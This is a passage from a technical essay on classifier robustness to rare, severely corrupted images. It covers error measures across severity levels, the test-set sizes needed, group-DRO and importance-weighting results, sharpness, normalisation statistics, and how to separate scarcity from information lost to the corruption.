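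A low average error can guarantee something about level 5 only if it is extremely low. Level 5 contributes $p_5 e_5$ to the average and no other level contributes less than zero, so $e_5$ can't exceed $E_{\text{average}}/p_5$. This limit would guarantee a level-5 error below 35 per cent only if the average error were at most about 0.1 per cent. Dividing the actual average of 15.6 per cent by $p_5 = 0.003$ gives a limit far above 100 per cent, which doesn't restrict the level-5 error at all.

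The equal-weight average is much more sensitive to the severe subset, but its weights, like those of the usual benchmark score, don't reflect how often each level occurs. It also lets a three-point improvement at level 1 offset a three-point decline at level 5. Holland and Hamada define the "max-balance gap" as the worst level's loss minus the equal-weight average of the losses. Measured in error rates, the gap on ImageNet30 is 12.5 points for Gaussian noise and less than 5 for JPEG compression.

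The worst-severity error, unlike the other two, is an upper bound on the overall error rate for any mixture of the six levels, because the overall rate is a weighted average of the errors at each level. The Gaussian-noise classifier on ImageNet30 will therefore be right between 65.3 and 87.5 per cent of the time in any mixture, provided that its accuracy at each level stays the same. This guarantee is conservative and doesn't depend on the Poisson law.

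None of the three measures depends on how errors are distributed within a level, and some images are much harder than others at the same severity. *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier* (Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues, 2020) shows ordinary CIFAR-10 images on which a trained network had its highest losses, and these are hard for a person to recognise too. The severity level also predicts difficulty better for some networks than for others. When Holland and Hamada trained a small convolutional network by ERM on CIFAR-100, its test losses at different levels overlapped far more than those of the wide network. A list of the small network's worst images would include many that are barely corrupted.

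### How many severe test images are enough

All three measures need an estimate of the error at level 5, and a random test set gives a poor one. Consider 10,000 test images in the Poisson proportions. Only about 31 of them are at level 5. If a classifier gets a fraction a of n independent images right, an approximate 95 per cent interval for its true accuracy is

$$a \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

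An accuracy of 65 per cent measured on 31 severely corrupted images has a margin of error of 17 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 82 per cent. The same test set contains about 3,700 clean images, enough to estimate clean accuracy to within about one point. A large random test set can therefore measure average accuracy very precisely while being nearly useless for measuring accuracy on the severe subset.

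Solving the formula for n gives the number of level-5 images needed for a given precision. The last column shows that number divided by the level-5 share, which is the size of a random test set that would contain that many level-5 images.

| Precision wanted (points) | Level-5 images needed | Random test set needed |
|---|---|---|
| ± 17 | 31 | 10,000 |
| ± 5 | 350 | 114,000 |
| ± 2 | 2,200 | 713,000 |
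| ± 1 | 8,700 | 2,850,000 |

Comparing two classifiers is harder still, because both estimates are uncertain. If each has an accuracy of about 65 per cent and is tested on a different set of 31 images, the interval for the difference in accuracy is plus or minus 24 points. Testing both on the same images usually helps, since they tend to succeed and fail on the same ones, but 31 images are still too few to detect an improvement of a few points.

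Small samples also make it uncertain which level is the worst. The ImageNet30 classifier with Gaussian noise has an accuracy of 71.2 per cent at level 4 and 65.3 per cent at level 5, but in a test on 10,000 random images, level 5 will score higher than level 4 by chance about one time in four. If several levels have similar error rates, the worst-severity error will usually be an overestimate, because the largest of several noisy numbers tends to be one that chance has pushed up.

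Giraudon and colleagues describe a related problem with the *radius of robustness*, the size of the smallest change to an input that makes the classifier get it wrong. Researchers often report either the mean radius over a validation set or the smallest one. Removing a single image can change the smallest radius completely, and the mean depends on the set's mix of easy and hard images. Giraudon and colleagues consider a comparison of two classifiers a very weak statistical test if the validation set leans towards easy or hard samples, even when both classifiers are tested on the same set. They propose weighting the images by difficulty, estimated from the loss. The worst-severity error is less sensitive to single images than the smallest radius because it is a mean over a whole level, but it loses this advantage when the level contains only a few dozen images.

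With artificial corruption, a program can easily damage the entire test set at level 5, which gives 10,000 images, enough to measure accuracy to within about one percentage point. With naturally damaged photographs, researchers have to search for severe examples and sample them more often than they occur. They can still recover the average error by weighting each level's error rate by how often that level actually occurs.

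It isn't entirely clear how the test images for the accuracies in the table were chosen. Huang and colleagues write that they test performance "on each data distribution", which suggests a full test set at every level. Holland and Hamada instead take the test images to be drawn from the same Poisson mixture as the training images. In that case, a CIFAR test set of 10,000 would contain about 37 level-5 images, and the accuracy of 78.8 per cent from a single run would be uncertain by 13 points either way. The reported standard deviations suggest a full test set, because they are no larger at level 5 than at level 0. If level 5 had a hundred times fewer test images than level 0, its results should have varied far more from run to run.

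### Rarity and damage rise together

From level 1 upwards, examples at each level in this experiment are both rarer and more damaged than those at the level before, so the fall in accuracy by itself is weak evidence against average-loss training.

Some comparisons within the table show that damage matters by itself. Levels 0 and 1 are equally common in training, so rarity can't explain why accuracy falls between them in eleven of the twelve rows, by 1.8 points on average over all twelve. The gap between corruption types can be larger. On ImageNet30, level-5 JPEG and level-5 Gaussian-noise images are equally rare, but the classifiers get 78.2 per cent of the JPEG images right and only 65.3 per cent of the noisy ones. That 13-point gap must have to do with what the corruption does to the image.

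Snow on ImageNet30 is the oddest case. Level 5 is less than a quarter as common as level 4, yet accuracy is 0.3 points higher at level 5. Either the extra rarity did no harm, or level-5 snow is easier to see through than level-4 snow and the two effects cancelled. The second explanation is quite possible, because Becker and colleagues found that measured damage does not always rise steadily with the level.

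Isolating the effect of rarity is much harder. Accuracy tends to fall most steeply at the rare end, by an average of 4.4 points from level 4 to level 5, compared with 1.8 from level 0 to level 1. Rarity could explain this, but so could the last step of the scale adding the most damage. Comparing CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 doesn't isolate rarity either. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many level-5 images per class, and its accuracy falls by more points for all four corruptions, but it also has a tenth as many clean images per class and is a harder task throughout. Its errors also grow by a smaller factor, 1.6 with Gaussian noise compared with 2.3 on CIFAR-10.

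The missing experiment is to train the same network on the same number of images, with a sixth of them at each level, and test it again. In the CIFAR sets, this would raise the number of level-5 images from 146 to about 6,700. Any improvement at level 5 would show how much of the fall was due to scarcity, and most of what remained would be due to the damage. Training another network with no level-5 images would show what the original 146 contributed.

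Huang and colleagues report neither of these controls. Holland and Hamada ran the control with equal shares and describe its effect on the wide network's balanced accuracy as "quite minor". However, balanced accuracy averages over six levels, so a gain at one level raises it by only a sixth of that gain.

### Does the network fit its severe training images?

Huang and colleagues expect ERM to make large errors even on the severely corrupted training images, but their tables give only test accuracy. For each severity level, they also plot the sharpness of the loss during training and the size of the gradient on a validation set, but neither is an error rate on the training images.

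The distinction matters because the same test error can have two different causes. At level 5 on ImageNet30 with Gaussian noise, the test error is 34.7 per cent. If the training error at that level is close to zero, nearly all of the test error is a *generalisation gap*, the difference between error on test examples and error on training examples of the same kind. The network has then fitted the severe training images but learned too little that carries over to new ones, and giving those images more weight in the loss may not help much. If the training error is 30 per cent instead, the gap is less than 5 points and the network hasn't fitted the severe images, so more weight or longer training would be an obvious thing to try.

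The overall training accuracy doesn't show whether the network classifies the level-5 training images correctly, because it could be 99.6 per cent even if the network got every one of them wrong. The average training loss, which Holland and Hamada plot for the wide network, has the same weakness. The error rate on the 146 level-5 training images alone would answer the question, and it would take a few seconds to compute.

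Until somebody reports that number, the best clue is Huang and colleagues' argument against DRO. They attribute DRO's weak test results to an overparameterised network that concentrates on a few severe training images and generalises badly from them. They used the same architecture for ERM, so the network probably has enough capacity to fit those images, though 200 passes of average-loss training may or may not be enough to do it.

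## Why a few fitted examples do not generalise

If the network fits its severely corrupted training images, the severity levels no longer conflict in training, and any errors on new severely corrupted images must come from a generalisation gap. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) reports both training and test errors for rare groups that are not defined by corruption severity.

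### Perfect in training, poor on new examples

Sagawa and colleagues used three data sets, each with a cue that usually agrees with the label. Waterbirds contains bird photographs placed on new backgrounds, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. CelebA contains celebrity faces with blond or dark hair, and few of the blond people are men. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. When a pair contains a word such as "never", the sentences usually contradict each other, and one rarely follows from the other.

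They trained standard networks by ERM until the training loss had almost vanished (ResNet50 for the images, BERT for the text).

| Data set | Smallest group, share of training set | Worst-group training accuracy | Average test accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 (1.2%) | 100.0% | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA | 1,387 (0.9%) | 99.9% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 (0.7%) | 99.9% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

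Accuracy on the worst group falls by 34 to 59 points between training and test, while average accuracy falls by 3 to 17 points. On CelebA, a task with two possible answers, the network gets 99.9 per cent of the worst group right in training but does worse than random guessing on that group at test.

A model with almost no training loss on any group nearly minimises both the average loss and the worst group's loss. Sagawa and colleagues checked this by also training with group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group. Its worst-group test accuracy was 41.1 per cent on CelebA, the same as ERM's, and 66.4 per cent on MultiNLI. They describe the two methods as performing similarly, but on Waterbirds group DRO reached 76.9 per cent, 17 points more than ERM. Models with the same low training loss can evidently perform differently on new examples, depending on how they were trained.

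They then made it harder for the networks to fit everything. An *L2 penalty* adds a multiple of the squared length of the parameter vector to the loss, which discourages large parameters. *Early stopping* ends training after a few passes. Under ERM, the results on Waterbirds were:

| Training | Worst-group training accuracy | Worst-group test accuracy | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100.0% | 60.0% | 97.3% |
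| Strong L2 penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 95.7% |
| Early stopping | 7.1% | 6.7% | 93.8% |

The generalisation gap of the worst group shrinks from 40 points to 14 and then to less than one, but its test accuracy gets much worse. When a network can't fit every image, ERM leaves the rare group poorly fitted. So the same network, data and objective can fail on the rare group either by fitting its training examples without generalising or by not fitting them well, and average test accuracy barely differs between the two. Regularisation, meaning anything that limits how closely the network fits the training data, substantially improved the worst group's test accuracy only when combined with an objective that gave the group more influence.

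### How the gap depends on group size

Sagawa and colleagues estimate the generalisation gap of group g by

$$\hat{\delta}_g = \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant that stands for the capacity of the model. They choose C by trial.

Because of sampling error, the average loss of a fixed model on n independent examples typically differs from its expected loss by an amount proportional to 1/√n. The difference is larger for a model trained on those examples, because it has adapted to them. Many theoretical bounds account for this by multiplying 1/√n by a measure of capacity.

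In the Poisson mixture, clean images are 120 times as common as level-5 images, so the estimated gap in loss at level 5 is √120, or about 11, times the gap on clean images. If the gap on clean images were 0.02, the estimated gap at level 5 would be about 0.22.

The estimate is a heuristic, and it doesn't fit Waterbirds especially well. In a strongly regularised network trained by group DRO, the gap in accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest, a ratio of about 15. The smallest group has 56 of the 4,795 images, so the largest has at most 4,739, and the formula predicts a ratio of at most √(4,739/56), or about 9. The comparison is rough because the formula is for losses, not accuracy, but it suggests that something besides size contributes to the small group's gap.

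### Why weights on the loss fade

Multiplying the loss on each level-5 image by 120, to compensate for the scarcity of these images, has little effect if that loss is already close to zero. The multiplied loss and its gradient are still close to zero.

The logarithmic loss never reaches zero exactly, so training continues after the network has classified every training image correctly, mostly by making its scores larger. Write r for the overall scale of the scores and $m_i$ for the margin of example i, the lead of the correct class when the scale is 1. The loss on a well-fitted example is then roughly $e^{-r m_i}$, and a weight $w_i$ changes it to

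$$w_i\,e^{-r m_i} = e^{-(r m_i - \ln w_i)}$$

A weight of 120 therefore has the same effect as reducing $r m_i$ by ln 120, or 4.8. When $r m_i$ is 5, this removes nearly all of it. When $r m_i$ is 500, the reduction is about 1 per cent. For linear classifiers on data they can separate, the scale grows without limit, and the boundary approaches the one with the largest possible margin. That boundary depends on where the training examples lie, not on their weights.

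Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether ordinary networks behave in the same way. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected the share of test images that the network called dogs early in training, but after 1,000 passes there was no clear relation between the two. For the average test image, 82 per cent of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label. Networks with the same weights but different random starting points agreed 78 per cent of the time. (The first figure uses majority votes over nine starting points, which tends to raise agreement.)

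Removing images had a lasting effect on Byrd and Lipton's networks, but weighting images did not. When they discarded part of one class, the networks assigned more test images to the other class, and weights chosen to compensate did not restore the balance. This is discouraging for severe corruption, because giving fifteen frog images a weight of 120 does not add any new frog images to the training set.

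Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove that for a linear classifier on separable data, weights change how quickly the boundary approaches its limit but not the limit itself. Their bound on the remaining distance shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps, so halving the bound requires squaring the number of steps. Weights can therefore matter throughout a training run of practical length. Byrd and Lipton found the same slowness in practice. With extreme weights, BERT's predictions took more than 100 passes to settle, while people usually fine-tune it for three or four.

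Xu and colleagues also prove that weights do change the final solution when the classifier can't separate the training data. That is the case in the one-parameter example, where the model has to divide its errors between groups.

An L2 penalty gives weights a lasting effect because it stops the scale r from growing, so ln w stays large enough to matter. Byrd and Lipton found some effect with a penalty coefficient of 0.001. *Dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, does not limit the scale, and it did not restore the weights' effect. Słowik and Bottou treat regularisation as if it replaced each training example with a small cloud of variations. The model can't bring the loss to zero on the whole cloud, so some loss remains for the weights to act on.

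The effect of a weight therefore depends on weight decay (in practice, an L2 penalty), an apparently unrelated setting. Huang and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0005, which is between Byrd and Lipton's 0.001 and the 0.0001 at which Sagawa and colleagues' image networks still fitted all their training examples. We can't tell from these figures alone how much a weight of 120 would have achieved in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

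### Sharpness around the severe examples

Why would a network that fits fifteen noisy frogs misclassify the sixteenth? Huang and colleagues explain it by *sharpness*, the largest rise in loss that a small change in the parameters can cause:

$$R(\theta) = \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_2 \le \rho}\big[L(\theta+\epsilon) - L(\theta)\big]$$

Here ε is the change and ρ is its maximum length, which is 0.05 in the paper. The one-parameter losses w² and 100w² are both zero at w = 0, so we can't tell their minima apart by training loss. Moving w by 0.05 raises the first loss to 0.0025 and the second to 0.25, so the second minimum is 100 times as sharp.

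They argue that severe examples are few and lie far apart in the high-dimensional space of images. Training never covers the area around each one, so the loss is low at the training image but rises steeply nearby. A new severe image is likely to fall in one of these uncovered areas.

The argument moves between two spaces. New images differ from old ones in their pixels, whereas sharpness concerns changes in parameters. A little algebra connects them. If the first layer of a network multiplies an image x by a matrix W, then for a new image x + δ,

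$$W(x+\delta) = (W+E)\,x, \qquad E = \frac{W\delta x^{\top}}{\lVert x\rVert^2}$$

The network responds to the new image exactly as a slightly altered network would respond to the old one. If small alterations barely raise the loss on x, nearby images with the same label should have a low loss too. But "nearby" is a demanding condition. Two different frogs under independent heavy noise differ in almost every pixel, so a loss that is flat in a small neighbourhood of one may tell us nothing about the other. (The convolutional layers in image networks also reuse the same parameters across the picture, which rules out most alterations of the form E.)

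In *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness*, Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) prove that a model with a flatter loss has a tighter bound on its error when the test distribution differs from the training distribution. They divide the space of examples into regions and use a measure of sharpness to bound how much the loss varies within a region. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer whose hidden parameters are random and fixed, which are much simpler than a 28-layer image classifier.

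In Huang and colleagues' plots, sharpness during training increases gradually with severity. This agrees with their explanation, but it would also happen for less interesting reasons. More severe images are both rarer and more damaged, so the curves don't separate the two effects. For small ρ, sharpness is approximately ρ times the length of the gradient wherever the gradient isn't zero. Images the network hasn't yet fitted tend to have large gradients, so high sharpness at level 5 could mean that the severe images are still unfitted rather than fitted too narrowly.

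Their experiment with *sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM) is more informative. SAM trained the network to have a low average loss throughout a small neighbourhood of its parameters. On CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise, it raised clean accuracy from ERM's 90.9 per cent to 93.2 but lowered level-5 accuracy from 78.8 to 75.4. Level-5 images are so rare that a parameter change that raises only their loss, by 1, raises the average by 0.003. SAM's objective therefore barely penalises such a change, and the average loss can be flat where the loss on severely corrupted images is very sharp.

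### Doubts about sharpness as a cause

The usual argument for flat minima is that they give simpler models. As *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) summarises it, the parameters at a flat minimum need little numerical precision, so a short description of the model suffices. The paper also repeats an old objection, that rescaling the parameters can change the flatness by any amount without changing what the model computes.

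Rescaling a model's parameters can change the sharpness of its loss without changing its predictions. Suppose a model multiplies its input by uv and has loss (uv − 1)². The settings u = v = 1 and u = 10, v = 0.1 give identical predictions and zero loss, but the greatest curvature of the loss is 4 at the first and about 200 at the second. Zou and colleagues' measure includes the squared length of the trained parameters, which cancels this kind of rescaling in their networks. Rescaling is also less of a problem for Huang and colleagues' curves than for comparisons between networks, because all the severity levels in one network share the same parameters.

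*Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves that flat minima can generalise poorly even in smooth convex problems that some model solves perfectly, as can models trained with SAM. Conversely, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that tightening the decision boundary in synthetic problems could increase sharpness even when the model generalised perfectly. In their larger experiments, weight decay, data augmentation and SAM itself often led to sharper minima, sometimes with better accuracy and robustness. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) conjectures that flat minima may generalise badly when data is scarce.

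None of these works studies rare, severe corruption, but they make it unsafe to infer poor generalisation from high sharpness alone. Huang and colleagues penalised sharpness at the worst severity level, which improved their level-5 results. This is better evidence of a link than the curves, though the penalty may have helped for reasons other than reducing sharpness.

### Normalisation tuned to clean images

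Image networks usually contain *batch normalisation* layers, which rescale the features (intermediate quantities) that the network computes from an image. For a feature g, the layer returns

$$\hat{g} = \gamma\,\frac{g-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

During training, μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation over the current batch. At test time, the layer uses running averages of these values from training. The network learns the scale γ and the offset β.

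The mean and standard deviation that the normalisation layer uses come almost entirely from the common images. Suppose a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on 99.7 per cent of the images, and mean 2 and standard deviation 2 on the rest, the level-5 images. The overall mean is 0.006 and the overall standard deviation is 1.01. After normalisation, the level-5 features still have a mean and a standard deviation of nearly 2, so the layer has barely changed them. Later layers then have to process features on two different scales.

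Most experiments on this problem use adversarial images instead of naturally damaged ones. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) found that clean and adversarial images produce clearly different running statistics even though they pass through the same filters. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019) therefore gives adversarial images their own normalisation layer, and suggests adding another if the training set also contains distorted images.

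Normalisation statistics from the wrong kind of image can greatly reduce accuracy. In *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020), a network for handwritten digits classified 7 per cent of adversarial images correctly with its stored training statistics, which came only from clean images, and 69 per cent with statistics from the test batch. A network that trains on a few severely corrupted images can adapt its later layers to them, so its accuracy should fall less.

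It isn't clear that the statistics cause the problem, though. In *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022), when clean and adversarial images shared everything in the normalisation layers, accuracy on adversarial images soon dropped far below the roughly 34 per cent achieved with separate layers. Sharing μ and σ but learning a separate γ and β for each kind of image kept accuracy high on both. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) found much the same for two kinds of data augmentation. Using a single layer for both made the results significantly worse, while separating either the statistics or the learned parameters worked. Perhaps each kind of image needs a few parameters of its own, in which case the problem is again the conflict over shared parameters.

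Neither arrangement is easy to apply to level-5 images. A batch of 128 images contains only 0.4 level-5 images on average, too few for stable separate statistics. There is also no indication at test time of which set of statistics to use, a problem that *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) points out for adversarial images. Some other normalisation layers compute statistics separately for each image, so the clean majority at least doesn't determine the statistics used for corrupted images.

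### Waterbirds on land and frogs in noise

How much of Sagawa and colleagues' result carries over to corruption? In Waterbirds, the network learns a pattern from the majority that is wrong for the minority. A water background usually indicates a waterbird in the training images, but the background of a waterbird on land suggests the wrong answer. A network can use the background to classify the majority and memorise the 56 exceptions individually. This gives perfect training accuracy but does little to help the network classify a new exception.

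Noise on a photograph of a frog is not evidence for any other class. Huang and colleagues state that corruption introduces no such misleading correlation, and in their experiments severity is independent of the label. What the network learns from cleaner frog photographs should therefore help it with noisy ones.

The accuracies suggest that the misleading cue does more harm than scarcity. On CelebA, the worst group falls below chance although even the smallest group has 1,387 training examples. The CIFAR-10 classifiers got most level-5 images right after training on about fifteen of them per class.

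The square-root formula allows a rougher check. If Huang and colleagues' networks fit nearly all their training images, the generalisation gap at each level is about equal to the test error. In their twelve experiments, the level-5 error is between 1.3 and 2.8 times the clean error, far below 11 times. For CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise, the ratio is 2.3. About 40,000 images remain for training after the code sets aside a validation set, and about 14,700 of them are clean. The formula would give a ratio of 2.3 if about 2,700 of the 40,000 were at level 5, but only 146 are. Errors are not losses, so the 2,700 shouldn't be taken literally, but the severe images clearly don't behave like an isolated group of their size. The damage itself also causes some of the level-5 error, so scarcity explains even less of the difference.

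*Focus on the Common Good* (Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi, 2021) uses a toy problem to show that training on a neighbouring group can help a rare group more than training on the rare group itself. The problem has three groups of 499, 499 and 2 examples. The correct boundary between the classes turns by 30 degrees from each group to the next, so the second group's boundary lies between the other two. Group DRO split its training weight between the two outer groups, including the one with two examples. Piratla and colleagues' method favours groups whose gradients also lower the loss on the others, and it trained mostly on the middle group. Its worst-group test loss was 0.59, compared with 0.77 for group DRO. They designed the problem so that the middle boundary suits all three groups best. Corruption levels may have a similar order, with levels 3 and 4 between the clean images and level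 5, but Huang and colleagues don't measure how much training on one level helps another.

The analogy with Waterbirds is much closer when severity and class are related. If most of the snow-covered photographs in a collection show huskies, snow is as good a cue for "husky" as water is for "waterbird". The few cats photographed in a snowstorm are then like the waterbirds on land. The network has learned too little about them, and it has also learned to associate snow with the wrong class.

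## Separating scarcity from lost information

Adding severely corrupted training images, or giving the existing ones more weight, can make up for their scarcity but can't restore information that the corruption has removed. With enough noise, the same image could show a frog or a toad, and a model can't tell which, however much it is trained.

### Irreducible and excess error

For a damaged image x, let P(y | x) be the probability that the correct label is y, given everything visible in x. The best possible predictor picks the most probable label, so it is wrong with probability 1 − max P(y | x). Averaging this over the images at severity level s gives the *irreducible error* of that level:

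$$e_s^{*} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{level } s}\Big[\,1-\max_{y} P(y \mid x)\Big]$$

The rest of a model's error at that level, $e_s - e_s^{*}$, is its *excess error*.

Suppose that half of the level-5 images clearly show which animal is in them, and the other half leave two animals equally likely. The best predictor gets the clear half right and is wrong on half of the others, so the irreducible error is 25 per cent. If a model has an error of 35 per cent at level 5, roughly that of the ERM classifier for ImageNet30 with Gaussian noise, its excess error is 10 points. Adding severely corrupted training images, giving them a higher weight and using a better optimiser can together remove at most those 10 points, which would raise accuracy from 65 to 75 per cent.

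The measured error of 35 per cent is compatible with an irreducible error of either 25 or 5 per cent. If it were 5 per cent, the same model could improve by 30 points. (The 25 per cent is invented for the example, since nobody knows P(y | x) for real photographs.) The error above the irreducible level need not all come from scarcity, because the model may be too small or training may have stopped too early.

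Irreducible error is the lowest error a model can expect on new images, but it can have a lower error on its training set. An overparameterised network can memorise the labels of 146 severe images even if the best predictor would misclassify a quarter of new ones. Zero training error at level 5 is therefore no evidence that the images still determine their labels.

Losses split in the same way as error rates. For the squared loss, Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, write the split as

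$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h(X)-Y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(h(X)-h_0(X))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\big]$$

Here h is the model and $h_0(X)$ is the mean of Y given X, which is the best prediction. The last term doesn't contain h, so training can't change it. If two answers, coded 0 and 1, are equally likely, the best prediction is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25. With the logarithmic loss, the average loss on such an image is at least ln 2, or about 0.69.

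Damage can't lower the irreducible error. Anyone with the clean photograph could add the damage and then apply the best predictor for damaged images, so the best predictor for clean images does at least as well. For the same reason, software that tries to restore a damaged picture can't lower the irreducible error either. It computes the restored picture from the damaged one, so it adds no information about this particular frog, though it may make the picture easier for a network to classify.

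The test error of any classifier is an easily measured upper limit on the irreducible error, apart from sampling error, because no classifier has a lower expected error than the best possible predictor. A better classifier gives a tighter limit. I know of no equally simple lower limit.

 People and models that all fail on an image may be missing the same clue.

### Varying only the number of severe images

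An experiment can separate scarcity from lost information by keeping the level-5 test images fixed and changing only the number of level-5 training images. Excess error from scarcity should shrink as that number grows, while irreducible error stays the same.

The table shows what to expect for a model that starts at 35 per cent error with 150 severe training images. It assumes that all the excess error comes from scarcity and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of severe images. Real learning curves may fall faster or more slowly.

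| Severe training images | Error if 25% is irreducible | Error if 5% is irreducible |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| 600 | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| 2,400 | 27.5% | 12.5% |
| 15,000 | 26.0% | 8.0% |

Quadrupling the number of severe images would separate the two cases by 10 points, a gap that is easy to detect with a test set of a few thousand level-5 images. But the error at which the curve flattens is only an upper limit on the irreducible error, because a small network may stop improving well before it reaches the best predictor's error.

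Adding 450 severe (level 5) images to the original 150 quadruples their influence on the average loss, so an improvement could come from that influence and not from the new examples. A second training run can control for this by using each of the original 150 images four times, which gives level 5 the same share of the loss in both runs. If the clean images and the number of training steps also stay the same, any difference between the runs is due to the new images.

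The value of a new severe image also depends on whether the underlying photograph is new. Adding fresh noise to an old photograph of a frog teaches a network more about noise, while corrupting a photograph of another frog also teaches it more about frogs. *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the severity settings of CIFAR-C, the corrupted version of the CIFAR test sets, are inconsistent, and supplies a corrected version. At a minimum, the same code should generate the "level 5" images used in training and testing.

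### The nearest evidence

None of the experiments below makes this comparison without confounds. Holland and Hamada's control with equal shares comes close, but it changes the number of images at every level at once.

Jain, Lawrence and colleagues vary the size of a rare group in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022), but their groups are kinds of object, not severity levels. They trained networks to recognise the twenty broad categories of CIFAR-100, each made up of five narrower classes. In each category they removed part of one class, such as the beavers among the aquatic mammals, in steps from 10 per cent upwards. As they removed more images, a simple classifier could predict the network's errors more reliably, and where its predictions were more reliable, accuracy on the depleted class tended to be lower. Scarcity alone can evidently cause such a failure, because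 removing beavers from the training set doesn't change the beaver images in the test set.

In another experiment, they added Gaussian noise to 10 per cent of the ImageNet training images and half of the test images. A ResNet18 classified 48.9 per cent of all test images correctly and 43.0 per cent of the noisy ones, which implies about 54.8 per cent of the clean ones. They don't expect upweighting the noisy images or adding more of them to help, because they regard these images as hard rather than under-represented.

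This is an expectation, and they did not test it. It is plausible that scarcity matters little here, since 10 per cent of ImageNet's training set is roughly 128 noisy images per class, compared with fifteen in the Poisson mixture for CIFAR-10. But the 12-point gap between clean and noisy images isn't a measurement of lost information. The network also gets 45 per cent of the clean images wrong, so it is far from the best possible predictor. Jain and colleagues call the corruption light, which would leave most of the information in place. (They give the variance of the noise as 0.26. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is a standard deviation of 0.51, half the range from black to white, and hardly light. The 0.26 may really be the standard deviation.)

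*Bridging the Generalization Gap in Adverse Weather Segmentation* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) changes the share of degraded images in training. The task is segmentation, assigning every pixel of a street scene to one of ten classes. The score is the mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the overlap between the predicted and true areas of a class divided by their combined area, averaged over the classes. The training set has 513 scenes from fixed outdoor cameras, each with clean images and images degraded by blur, darkness, snow, haze or glare.

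On 103 held-out scenes, a network fine-tuned only on clean images scored 59.3 per cent, one fine-tuned only on degraded images scored 61.2, and one fine-tuned on an equal mix scored 62.9. The mix scored 3.6 points higher than clean images alone, so at least that much of the clean-only network's shortfall was not due to lost information. It also scored 1.7 points higher than degraded images alone, which suggests that clean images contribute something the degraded ones lack. The scores don't separate mild from severe weather, so we can't tell from them where on the severity scale the gain occurred.

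Two other results fit the distinction between lost information and excess error. Restoring the images before segmentation worsened the score, while averaging the network's predictions over all the frames of a scene, taken in different weather, consistently improved it. Extra frames can lower the irreducible error because a second photograph may show what snow hides in the first.

### Training on mild or severe damage

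*From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) holds the number of corrupted training images fixed and varies their severity. It uses CURE-TSR, a collection of traffic-sign images in 14 classes with five severity levels of corruption. A small network with two convolutional layers was trained on 19,610 clean images, each paired with a corrupted counterpart at severity 2 or 5. A second network, trained to imitate snow or rain, generated the counterparts. The tests used 3,334 images per severity level, and the results are averages over five training runs.

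There were three main ways to choose the counterpart. The simplest drew one at random, the second drew ten and kept the one with the highest loss, and the third used ten gradient steps to search for a damaging one. The ERM baseline was trained only on clean images.

The snow results are roughly as expected. At test severity 5, the network trained only on clean data fell below 70 per cent accuracy, while all three methods reached about 76 per cent when trained at severity 5. Training at severity 5 rather than severity 2 added 2 to 3 points for the worst-of-ten method and for a hybrid that starts the gradient search from a random draw.

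The gain came with slightly worse results on mild snow, mostly in *calibration*, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. With the gradient search, the expected calibration error (the average gap between the two) at test severity 2 was 4.1 per cent after training at severity 5 and 3.6 per cent after training at severity 2.

Rain gave the opposite result. These are the accuracies on severity-5 rain:

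| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean images only | 57.9% |
| Random draw, severity 5 | 59.2% |
| Worst of ten, severity 5 | 59.5% |
| Gradient search, severity 5 | 62.8% |
| Random draw, severity 2 | 66.1% |
| Gradient search, severity 2 | 70.2% |

With random draws, adding a severe counterpart to every clean image raised accuracy by only 1.3 points and left an error of 41 per cent. The network trained on mild rain with the gradient search got 70.2 per cent of the same test images right, so the irreducible error is at most about 30 per cent. At least 11 of the 41 points were therefore excess error that thousands of severe training images had not removed.

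Martínez-Martínez and colleagues conclude that the best training severity depends on the type of corruption. They don't establish why training on mild rain worked better. The generated severe rain may not have looked like the severe rain in the test set, or it may have hidden so much of each sign that the network learned little from the images. They acknowledge that their evidence comes from one data set and one very small network.

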